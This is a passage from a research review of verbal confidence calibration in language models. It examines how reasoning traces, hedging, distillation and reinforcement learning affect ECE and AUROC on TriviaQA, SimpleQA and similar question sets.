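| Also without hedging words | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Also without alternatives | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

The forced self-assessment, as already seen, has little effect on ECE.

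Hedging words and the exploration of alternatives contribute about equally to calibration in Yoon and colleagues' results. Comparing each row of their table with the one above it separates the two effects. On TriviaQA, removing the hedges adds 0.046 to the ECE, and removing the alternatives adds another 0.052. On NonambigQA, the increases are 0.075 and 0.079. Yoon and colleagues conclude instead that exploring alternatives and backtracking matter most, because ECE on TriviaQA rises from 0.042 to 0.161 when the reasoning is linear. But the linear traces also lack the self-assessment, and GPT-4.1 was also instructed to remove hedging words from them.

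Hedging words and alternatives affect discrimination differently. Removing the hedging words made the model more overconfident but raised its AUROC. On TriviaQA, it then chose almost only the 95% and 65% bins, and its answers were generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%. Removing the alternatives as well lowered AUROC by 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.06 on NonambigQA. This suggests that the hedges mainly lower confidence, while the alternatives help the model tell which answers to doubt.

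The result is also evidence against the idea that the model simply converts phrases like "I'm not sure" into a number, since it could still rank its answers after those phrases were removed. But the editing may have added new cues, because GPT-4.1 knows many of the answers and may have worded true statements more firmly than false ones, although it was told not to correct errors and accuracy barely changed. Some uncertainty also survives in neutral wording. For example, following its instructions, GPT-4.1 might rewrite a doubt about who wrote three books as a statement that either one person wrote them all or someone else took over.

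A linear trace, which argues directly for one answer, was hardly better for calibration than no trace. The model's average stated confidence on TriviaQA, estimated as before by adding ECE to accuracy, was about 89% with a linear trace and 85% without one. On NonambigQA, the figures were 84% and 82%. Linear reasoning seems to leave the model as overconfident as it is without a trace, or slightly more so. This may be why short step-by-step reasoning improved the calibration of older models so little.

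### Example traces for non-reasoning models

If the content of the trace causes the improvement, non-reasoning models should also benefit from writing similar traces. Yoon and colleagues gave non-reasoning models three of R1-Distill-Qwen's TriviaQA traces as examples in their prompts. They compared the results with those from the two-turn prompt. That prompt often did worse than the usual one, so the table includes the ECE for all three prompts.

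| Model | TriviaQA: usual prompt | Two turns | With examples | NonambigQA: usual prompt | Two turns | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.297 | 0.309 | 0.269 |
| GLM-4 | 0.084 | 0.150 | 0.029 | 0.246 | 0.338 | 0.126 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.096 | 0.302 | 0.326 | 0.279 |

All three models were better calibrated with the examples than with any comparison prompt. GLM-4 improved most. Its ECE matched that of its reasoning counterpart, GLM-Z1, on TriviaQA and was much lower than GLM-Z1's 0.209 on NonambigQA. Discrimination improved less consistently. Compared with the usual prompt, Qwen2.5-Instruct's AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.784 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.720 to 0.696 on NonambigQA.

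A model can therefore get much of the benefit without any training in reasoning. The experiment lacks a control with three examples of short, direct reasoning, so part of the gain may come from seeing worked examples of any kind. It also can't show whether the gain comes from the traces' hedging or from their search for alternatives, because a model that imitates the traces copies both.

### A separate model reads the trace

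If a trace contains the information the stated number is based on, another model should be able to infer a similar number from the trace alone. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested this with the same distilled model, which it calls R1-32B. The paper first compared the model's stated confidence with *semantic entropy*, a version of the repeated-sampling method that groups answers by meaning and calculates how widely they spread. When R1-32B answered without a trace, its stated confidence was a poor indicator of whether it was right, while semantic entropy remained informative.

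One proposed explanation is that repeated sampling explores the different answers a model might give, while a single direct answer does not. A long trace can do some of the same exploring within one response. R1-32B's stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones as its reasoning budget increased, even on simple factual questions that normally need no reasoning.

The preprint of *Read Your Own Mind* reports that a separate model, shown R1-32B's reasoning traces and asked how confident one should be in the answer, gave confidences very similar to R1-32B's own. The separate model had no access to R1-32B's internal activations, so much of what determines the number seems to be in the text.

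This result fits both explanations, because the reader sees the hedging words as well as the alternatives. The study also tested only one reasoning model, and the abstract of the published version no longer mentions the reader.

### Confidence before and after answering

Asking for a confidence before the model has reasoned also changes what the number means. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training both kinds of confidence, writes the question as $x$, the trace as $z$, the answer as $\hat{y}$, and correctness as $c$, which is 1 for a right answer. Before reasoning, the model can estimate only

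$$P(c = 1 \mid x),$$

the chance that it will solve the question. Afterwards it can estimate

$$P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}),$$

the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a question in six of ten attempts, 60% is a good estimate beforehand for all ten. After each attempt, a good estimate would be higher for the six right answers and lower for the four wrong ones.

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after answering. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a question, before attempting it. It then answered with step-by-step reasoning, and finally saw its own answer and estimated the chance that it was right. The test used 750 TriviaQA questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. Each cell in the table gives the score before answering, followed by the score after.

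| Model | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | TriviaQA | 0.195 / 0.194 | 0.567 / 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 / 0.315 | 0.719 / 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 / 0.286 | 0.679 / 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TriviaQA | 0.071 / 0.077 | 0.656 / 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 / 0.108 | 0.500 / 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 / 0.472 | 0.767 / 0.695 |

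Both estimates refer to the same answer, so a change in accuracy can't explain a change in ECE. On TriviaQA, answering barely changed calibration, and the small gains in AUROC are within the margin of error. The changes were larger on mathematics and logic. Claude's AUROC on mathematics rose from chance level to 0.791, but its calibration on logic puzzles got worse.

Kale limited each output to 450 tokens, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the large improvement R1-Distill-Qwen got from a trace on TriviaQA. That limit leaves little room to explore alternatives, so the models' answers were probably closer to the direct reasoning of instruction-tuned models, which did not improve calibration in the trace-cutting experiment either.

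The result was different for obscure facts. Kale also had native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, write 201 questions about events in local news. When the models stated their confidence after answering these questions instead of before, GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.287 and Claude's fell from 0.378 to 0.255. Trying to answer seems to have made the models less overconfident, even with little room for reasoning. They were still poor at telling which of their answers were wrong, with AUROCs after answering of only 0.579 for GPT-5.4 and 0.616 for Claude.

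In a separate analysis of 200 wrong answers from both models, those with invented facts had the highest confidence of any type of error. Confidence in these answers averaged 0.84 before the model answered and 0.76 afterwards.

### Real uncertainty or an inference from wording

Experiments on text alone can't show whether the stated number comes from doubt inside the model or doubt expressed in the trace, because the two usually occur together. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) directly changed the internal activations of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Qwen. After each point in a trace where the model reached an answer, they asked for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations at low-confidence points from the average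 at high-confidence points. The difference was a pattern they could add to or subtract from the model's activations.

Subtracting the internal pattern just before R1-Distill-Qwen stated its confidence lowered the number by up to 5.2 points. The preceding text was unchanged, so its wording can't explain the drop. Subtracting the pattern just after the model reached an answer made it about 40 percentage points more likely to continue with a word like "Wait" or "But". The same pattern can therefore influence both the doubts in the trace and the stated number, as one would expect if the trace reflects real uncertainty. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also presents evidence that stated confidence has an internal source, an assessment that models store while answering and retrieve later.

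This does not show that the signal is accurate, because Cheng and colleagues defined it by what the model stated, not by whether the answer was right. The activations may also partly encode hedges the model has just written. The questions came from mathematics, science and academic multiple-choice tests. Much of the apparent exploration in the traces was rechecking, since 84% to 89% of them contained only one distinct answer, which the models reached five to nine times on average.

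Other studies show that the wording of a trace helps predict errors. *SELFDOUBT* estimates uncertainty from the ratio of hedging to explicit self-checking in a trace. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked models whether they could answer a question, yes or no. They trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the model's reasoning about it, such as counts of "maybe", "wait" and "guess". On three of six question sets, the classifier predicted correctness at least as well as the model's own judgement, even when they averaged that judgement over 20 samples. On legal questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.788, against 0.474 for the model's judgement. On factual questions, the classifier did worse than GPT-4o's judgement (0.683 against 0.731) but slightly better than Claude 3 Haiku's (0.657 against 0.622).

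The classifier had an advantage because it learned from right and wrong answers how well each phrase predicts correctness. Still, its success suggests that models don't fully use the doubts in their traces when they state their confidence, though most of the models in this comparison were older ones without reasoning training. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) used a second pass to read finished traces and rate the answers, and reports that discrimination varied with the instructions even when the traces were identical.

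Moran and Whiting offer another interpretation of the results of Yoon and colleagues and of Podolak and Verma. When Moran and Whiting asked reasoning models whether they could solve a mathematics problem, the models often solved it first and based their judgement on the attempt. They regard this as computation rather than self-knowledge. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, since an attempt is legitimate evidence. But their interpretation implies that the stated confidence can be only as good as the attempt, which in factual recall consists of whatever related facts the model can bring up.

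Some models seem to make little use of their traces. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, one with extra calibration training. They measured confidence just before and just after the model wrote phrases like "wait" or "let me recheck". In the version without the extra training, the two figures differed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases, and neither version showed a systematic drop. Confidence was higher when the researchers hid the whole trace than when they hid three quarters of it.

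In the same experiments, the results were less extreme when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a different version. The untrained model's confidence stayed nearly the same in only about a fifth of cases. After calibration training, it stayed nearly the same in 34% to 48% of cases, so the training had made the stated confidence less dependent on the reasoning. Yang and colleagues tested small models on mathematical problems with images, and did not test long reasoning traces about facts. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that a doubt in the trace will lower the confidence stated after it.

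## Full-size and distilled reasoning models on rare facts

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is well calibrated on TriviaQA, where it answers most questions correctly. On SimpleQA it answers only about one question in fourteen correctly, so its stated confidence would have to average around 7% to be well calibrated. The actual average is more than ten times that.

Zeng and colleagues tested eight models on SimpleQA. At both 14 and 32 billion parameters, they compared an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, the R1-Distill model of the same size, and a third model that other developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to that R1-Distill model. At 14 billion parameters, the third model is DeepCoder, which was trained on coding problems. At 32 billion, it is Skywork-OR1 (OR1-Preview in Yoon and colleagues' paper), which was trained on mathematics. The other two are the full-size DeepSeek-R1 and the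 full-size, instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3. Every model could reason step by step before giving an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 6.0% | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 5.7% | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Distilled, then reinforced | 5.3% | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
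| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Distilled, then reinforced | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Full-size, instruction-tuned | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Full-size, reasoning | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

The distilled models were worse calibrated than the instruction-tuned models at both sizes. At 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning lowered ECE from 0.702 to 0.624, almost exactly the instruction-tuned model's score. At 14 billion, distillation raised ECE by 0.094 and reinforcement learning lowered it by only 0.014. Zeng and colleagues describe this pattern as U-shaped, with calibration worsening after distillation and partly recovering after reinforcement learning. The small recovery at 14 billion may have little to do with model size, because different organisations trained the two reinforcement-learning models, DeepCoder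 and Skywork-OR1, on different kinds of problem.

Among the full-size models, the reasoning model did much better, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515, though 0.324 is still a poor score.

On these questions, reasoning training changed how high the stated confidence was, but did little to help it separate right answers from wrong ones. All six smaller models have an AUROC between 0.611 and 0.632. Each gave only about 230 to 315 right answers, so differences of 0.02 are within sampling error. R1's AUROC is barely higher than V3's.

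Results are less one-sided on FreshQA, a set of questions, many with false premises, about fast-changing facts. The models answered between 32% and 54% of these correctly. ECE again rose with distillation, from 0.436 to 0.523 at 14 billion parameters and from 0.438 to 0.483 at 32 billion, and was lower for R1 (0.299) than for V3 (0.356). But AUROC improved, rising at 32 billion parameters from 0.732 for the instruction-tuned model to 0.769 after distillation and 0.789 after reinforcement learning. Reasoning seems to help a model rank its answers when it knows something about a fair share of the questions.

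### Stated confidence changes less than accuracy

The same distilled models were much better calibrated than the instruction-tuned ones on mathematics and science. On SuperGPQA, for example, distillation lowered ECE from 0.446 to 0.352 at 32 billion parameters. The table below compares SuperGPQA with SimpleQA. Average stated confidence is again estimated as accuracy plus ECE. Some SimpleQA estimates are ranges because the instruction-tuned models skipped many questions, which are included when calculating accuracy but not ECE.

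| Model | SuperGPQA accuracy | Stated confidence | SimpleQA accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29% | 81% | 6% | 69–71% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41% | 79% | 6% | 78% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 41% | 79% | 5% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 31% | 76% | 5% | 68–75% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 48% | 83% | 7% | 78% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 50% | 80% | 7% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 82% | 21% | 73–76% |
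| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 76% | 30% | 62–63% |

On SuperGPQA, the distilled models' ECE improved because they got more answers right. Their accuracy was 11 and 17 points higher than that of the instruction-tuned models, while their stated confidence was about 1 point lower at 14 billion parameters and 7 points higher at 32 billion. On SimpleQA, their confidence was between 3 and 10 points higher with almost no gain in accuracy, so ECE got worse. The distilled models stated nearly the same confidence on both sets, although they were about seven times as likely to be right on SuperGPQA.

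R1 is the exception in this table. It stated lower confidence than V3 on both sets but got more answers right, so higher accuracy alone does not explain its better calibration.

The prompt may have raised all of these figures. Its example answer had a confidence of 80%, which is close to the distilled models' averages. Every model saw the same example, so it can't explain the differences between them unless some models copy examples more readily than others. But an example with a confidence of 20% might have lowered ECE for every model.

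### Asking for confidence in a second message

The table below adds the SimpleQA ECEs for Zeng and colleagues' two other prompts. One asked for a probability, and the other, which they call self-reflection, asked for a confidence in a second message that showed the model the question and its own solution again.

| Model | Percentage | Probability | Second message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.625 | 0.664 | 0.515 |
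| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.719 | 0.709 | 0.738 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.623 | 0.614 | 0.506 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.656 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.515 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.551 |

Asking for a probability made little difference, but asking in a second message lowered ECE for all three instruction-tuned models and raised it for all five reasoning models. R1's ECE changed most, rising from 0.324 to 0.551, which is worse than V3's. If R1's accuracy stayed near 30%, its average stated confidence must have risen from just over 60% to about 85%.

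Zeng and colleagues conclude that only large reasoning models show consistent improvement in calibration on factual questions across prompts. Their SimpleQA results contradict this, since R1 loses its whole advantage when it is asked for its confidence in a second message. On FreshQA, R1 keeps a small lead over V3 with this prompt (an ECE of 0.324 against 0.338), but it is the only one of the eight models whose ECE does not improve.

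One possible reason is that the reasoning trace was missing from the second message. Chat interfaces usually drop earlier traces. If that happened here, R1 had to judge mostly from a confident final answer, without the doubts and alternatives in the trace. This would fit the experiments by Yoon and colleagues in which R1-Distill-Qwen became more overconfident as they removed hedges and alternatives from its trace. Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

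### Newer compact models

Two more recent models, Qwen3-14B and the reasoning version of Ministral-3-8B, are also very overconfident on rare facts. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both models on 1,000 questions from each set. They sampled ten reasoning traces per question and asked for a confidence from 1 to 100 after the answer.

| Question set | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
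|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.825 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral-3-8B | 66.4% | 0.247 | 0.669 |
| EntityQuestions | Qwen3-14B | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.812 |
| EntityQuestions | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Qwen3-14B | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.627 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Ministral-3-8B | 6.1% | 0.761 | 0.531 |

The models' confidence fell on harder questions, but by much less than their accuracy. Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 66 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on TriviaQA, while its average stated confidence was about 18 points lower, at roughly 73% compared with 91%. Ministral's accuracy fell by 60 points and its confidence by 9.

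A model can be poorly calibrated on obscure facts and still discriminate well between its right and wrong answers. Qwen3-14B's AUROC on EntityQuestions is almost as high as on TriviaQA, although its ECE is three times as high. Some EntityQuestions subjects are famous, so the model may be able to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. A small model has learned few of the facts in SimpleQA Verified, and Ministral's AUROC of 0.531 there is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

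On SimpleQA Verified, about 15% of Qwen3-14B's answers and 11% of Ministral's had no readable confidence, and the scores above exclude them. When Xi and colleagues counted each missing confidence as zero, which favors the models when most answers are wrong, ECE was still 0.545 for Qwen3-14B and 0.680 for Ministral.

Only one of these two models is clearly a distilled reasoning model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained Qwen3-14B and the smaller Qwen3 models in two stages. They first fine-tuned each model on responses from larger models, both with and without thinking. Then each model wrote its own responses, and the developers trained it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. This second stage still rewarded agreement with the larger model rather than correct answers. The R1-Distill models had only the first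 kind of training.

Ministral 3 was distilled in a different way, during pretraining. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how its developers cut layers and other parts out of Mistral Small 3.1 and used the larger model to guide the smaller one's pretraining. The reasoning version came from a later, separate round of training. Distillation in pretraining transfers general language ability and knowledge, so Ministral is not a distilled reasoning model in the sense used for R1-Distill.

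Xi and colleagues tested only compact reasoning models. Their results confirm that these models remain overconfident on rare facts, but can't show whether reasoning reduced or increased their overconfidence.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) make that comparison in *KoSimpleQA*. They had people write 938 short questions about Korean culture, from history to television shows, and kept only those that at least one of four strong models got wrong. They tested several models with thinking off and on, measuring confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. ECE covers only attempted questions, as in the study by Zeng and colleagues, and so does the accuracy below. Each cell gives the result without thinking, then the result with it.

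| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.8% / 0.8% | 0.850 / 0.811 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.6% / 2.5% | 0.911 / 0.841 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.2% / 5.0% | 0.889 / 0.820 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.3% / 8.1% | 0.899 / 0.766 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.1% / 12.3% | 0.847 / 0.732 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.6% / 12.6% | 0.819 / 0.746 |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED-14B | 33.6% / 34.5% | 0.615 / 0.558 |
| EXAONE 4.0-32B | 17.4% / 16.3% | 0.684 / 0.774 |

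Thinking lowered ECE at every Qwen3 size, including the five distilled ones. The paper's text reports that thinking brought negligible gains or slightly raised ECE for the two smallest models, but its table shows a clear fall for both. Accuracy rose by at most about three points, so most of the improvement came from lower stated confidence, which fell by 4 to 11 points. The distilled Qwen3-14B improved more than Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba used as a teacher for the smaller models. Thinking can evidently make a distilled model less overconfident, even on questions it mostly gets wrong.

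In contrast, EXAONE 4.0-32B's average stated confidence rose with thinking, from about 86% to 94%, while its accuracy fell slightly. Ko and colleagues suggest that differences in reasoning training explain why thinking did not make EXAONE more accurate. Those differences might also explain the rise in confidence, but Ko and colleagues did not test this.

Ko and colleagues switched thinking on and off in one model, whereas Zeng and colleagues compared a distilled model with a separately trained instruction-tuned one, so their seemingly conflicting results may be compatible. When Yoon and colleagues removed R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning traces, it was worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-Instruct even on TriviaQA. Fine-tuning on another model's traces may therefore raise confidence in general, while writing a trace lowers it again. The reduction more than offsets the increase on common facts, but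 apparently not on SimpleQA.

The non-thinking Qwen3 models were also easy to improve on, because their average stated confidence was between 86% and 95% on questions they nearly always got wrong. Thinking lowered that average, but not below 80% for any Qwen3 model.

### Training routes and agreement among samples

If distillation makes models overconfident and reinforcement learning partly corrects this, how developers train a reasoning model should affect its calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models trained in three ways: fine-tuning on reasoning traces followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, and fine-tuning alone, usually on a larger model's traces. The paper tests each model against the one it was trained from, or the closest available substitute.

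Models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning became slightly more accurate on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. DeepSeek-R1 got 28.5% of SimpleQA right, compared with 23.8% for V3, and Qwen3-32B went from 5.8% to 6.7% with its reasoning mode on. Most models trained only with fine-tuning lost accuracy on at least one set. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 7.4% of SimpleQA right, compared with 9.7% for its base model, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 63.2% to 47.2% on TriviaQA. Models trained only with reinforcement learning often did worst. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, for example, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

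To measure calibration, Yao and colleagues used agreement among ten samples per TriviaQA question, not stated confidence.

| Reasoning model | Route | ECE of starting model | ECE of reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Fine-tuning only | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuning only | 0.110 | 0.183 |

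The order matches the findings of Zeng and colleagues, but the evidence is thin. Each route has only one or two models, and the change for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is small. Most of the starting models are base models without instruction tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. DeepMath-Zero also lost 20 points of accuracy on TriviaQA, which would raise its ECE if its samples kept agreeing with one another. The figures suggest that a distilled model repeats its wrong answers too consistently, but they can't confirm that it overstates its confidence, because agreement and stated confidence can differ within the same model.

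Part of the damage seems to come from traces that keep repeating the same flawed idea and from final answers that don't match the trace. Yao and colleagues looked for both. Among wrong answers on TriviaQA, repetition occurred in 17.9% of a distilled R1 model's outputs and 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's, but in only 5.8% of GLM-Z1-32B's. Mismatches were rarer. In one, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz group, wrote that it was "not entirely confident", and then named Fred Hager in its answer. A confidence stated after that answer could not reflect the doubts in the trace, which were about Keppard.

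Another possible explanation is that training overwrites some of what the model knew. To check this, Yao and colleagues measured how much each model's weights differed from those of its starting model. GLM-Z1-32B's weights had changed the most by far, yet it gained accuracy, so the amount of change alone does not predict the loss of accuracy.

The paper also reports that fine-tuning alone and reinforcement learning alone remove information about uncertainty from a model's internal activations. This claim is based on hidden-state probes whose reported accuracies are almost all identical to the models' own TriviaQA accuracies. For example, both accuracies are 47.2% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 63.2% for its base model. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the probe results should not count as evidence unless Yao and colleagues explain it.

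### Large models and their smaller versions

Larger models were already better calibrated than smaller ones on obscure facts before R1 existed. When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in 2024, Wei and colleagues compared two of the company's large models with their smaller versions. The stated confidence of o1-preview was better calibrated than that of o1-mini, and GPT-4o's was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini's. The o1 models are reasoning models and the GPT-4o models are not, so the difference between large and small does not depend on reasoning. The large models also answered far more questions correctly. o1-preview got 42.7% right and o1-mini 8.1%, while GPT-4o got 38.2% and GPT-4o-mini 8.6%.

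*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a similar set of questions in Chinese, ranked the models in both OpenAI pairs in the same order. Among instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, calibration improved steadily from 3 to 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

Zeng and colleagues cite the SimpleQA paper as evidence that o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o, which would match their own finding for R1 and V3. The SimpleQA paper supports this only when calibration is measured by how often a model repeats an answer, and on that measure it ranks o1-preview highest. For stated confidence, it compares each large model only with its smaller version. The comparison of R1 with V3 is therefore the main evidence that reasoning training improves the calibration of a full-size model's stated confidence on rare facts.

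Both of those models are now old, and no 2026 study appears to have measured a current full-size reasoning model's stated confidence on SimpleQA or a similar set. Among the closest recent tests, Kale's test on local news in Marathi used obscure facts but allowed GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 little reasoning. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that the larger model of each generation had a lower Brier score in every family it tested. The gap was widest between Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. However, its questions were not specifically about rare facts, and the Brier score depends partly on accuracy.

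*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on question answering. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 123 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. This shows that a recent frontier model can still be overconfident. However, answering from evidence is a different task from answering from memory, and with accuracy this high, the calibration error can't be as large as it is on SimpleQA.

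### Size, knowledge and training

R1 has about twenty times as many parameters as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, was trained from a different base model, correctly answers four times as many SimpleQA questions, and had reinforcement learning as part of its training. Because the two models differ in all these ways, R1's results don't establish that full-size reasoning models in general state lower confidence when they are guessing and that distilled ones do not.

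R1's ECE on SimpleQA is 0.378 lower than the distilled model's, and more than half of that gap comes from R1's greater knowledge. On the questions each model attempted, R1 was about 23 points more accurate and stated about 15 points less confidence, and these two differences account for the whole gap. If R1 had stated the distilled model's average confidence of 78%, its ECE would have been only about 0.47. If the distilled model had stated R1's average of about 63%, its ECE would have been about 0.55, which is still very poor.

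Size and general knowledge alone do not seem to explain the 15-point difference in confidence. V3 is as large as R1 and has far more general knowledge than the Qwen2.5 models, but its average stated confidence of 73–76% is no lower than theirs. V3 is better calibrated than the Qwen2.5 models because it answers more questions correctly.

Reinforcement learning is a more likely cause. Skywork-OR1 began as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and further training on mathematics lowered its average confidence on SimpleQA from about 78% to 69% with almost no change in accuracy. This is the cleanest comparison available because the two models have the same size and origin. R1's confidence was also 10 to 14 points below V3's, although Zeng and colleagues note that R1 is not simply V3 with reinforcement learning added. But DeepCoder's confidence fell by only about 2 points. R1's low confidence also disappeared when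 the question came in a second message, so reinforcement learning did not give it a stable estimate of how likely its answers were to be right.

Distillation is also less clearly at fault than the SimpleQA table suggests, since thinking made the distilled Qwen3 models less overconfident about Korean facts. To separate the effect of distillation from that of size, researchers could fine-tune a full-size model on R1's traces, without reinforcement learning, and measure its stated confidence on SimpleQA. If its confidence stayed near V3's level or rose above it, reinforcement learning would be the more likely cause of R1's lower confidence. If its confidence fell to R1's level, training on the traces would be enough to produce the drop, provided that the model trained on them knows about as much as the one that generated them.

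## How question difficulty and skipped questions shape the calibration score

Yoon and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TriviaQA, while Zeng and colleagues measured 0.702 for the same model on SimpleQA. The model could have behaved similarly in both tests and still received such different scores, because ECE compares confidence with accuracy. If the model states about the same confidence on harder questions, its ECE rises steeply.

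### From ECE to average confidence

Adding a model's accuracy to its ECE has already served as a rough estimate of its average stated confidence. The reason it works is that ECE averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin while ignoring its sign. If we keep the signs, the weighted gaps add up to the difference between the overall averages:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

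When a model is overconfident in every bin, all the gaps are positive, so ignoring their signs changes nothing and the ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. When it is underconfident in some bins, positive and negative gaps partly cancel in the sum above but not in the ECE. In general, therefore,

$$\bigl|\,\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\,\bigr| \le \text{ECE}.$$

Mean confidence is thus at most accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if no bin is underconfident. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) proves a more general version of this inequality that does not need bins.

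The proof also splits the difference between mean confidence and accuracy into two parts. The first is the average confidence in wrong answers times the share of answers that are wrong. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is the average shortfall from 100% confidence in right answers times the share that are right. R1-Distill-Qwen gets about 28% of TriviaQA questions wrong and 93% of SimpleQA questions, so its confidence in wrong answers counts more than three times as heavily on SimpleQA.

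### One model on three question sets

The fairest comparison between the two studies uses the results where models stated their confidence as a bare number, since Zeng and colleagues did not offer labelled bins. The last column below is accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE).

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72% | 0.184 | 91% |
| NonambigQA | 48% | 0.380 | 86% |
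| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.702 | 78% |

From TriviaQA to SimpleQA, accuracy falls by 65 points but stated confidence falls by only about 13, so ECE rises by the remaining 52 points. A model with the same accuracy that stated 85% confidence for every answer would have ECEs of 0.13, 0.37 and 0.78 on the three sets, not far from the real figures.

These estimates assume that the model is overconfident in every bin. That may not hold on TriviaQA, where some moderately confident answers could be right more often than their stated confidence implies. The true average there would then be below 91%, and the fall in confidence between the sets could be even smaller. On SimpleQA the assumption must be close to true, because a bin can be underconfident only if it contains right answers, and the model gave few. Even if it had given every right answer a confidence near zero, its average would still be about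 63%, and its AUROC of 0.611 rules out a case that extreme.

Another weakness of the SimpleQA row is that its ECE covers only the questions the model attempted, while its accuracy covers all of them. Zeng and colleagues do not report accuracy on the attempted questions separately. This hardly matters for R1-Distill-Qwen, which skipped so few questions that its accuracy on the ones it attempted can't exceed 7.4%.

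The table also combines results from two papers that used different prompts and sampling settings. Some of the 13-point fall may come from these differences, such as the 80% example in Zeng and colleagues' prompt, rather than from the harder questions.

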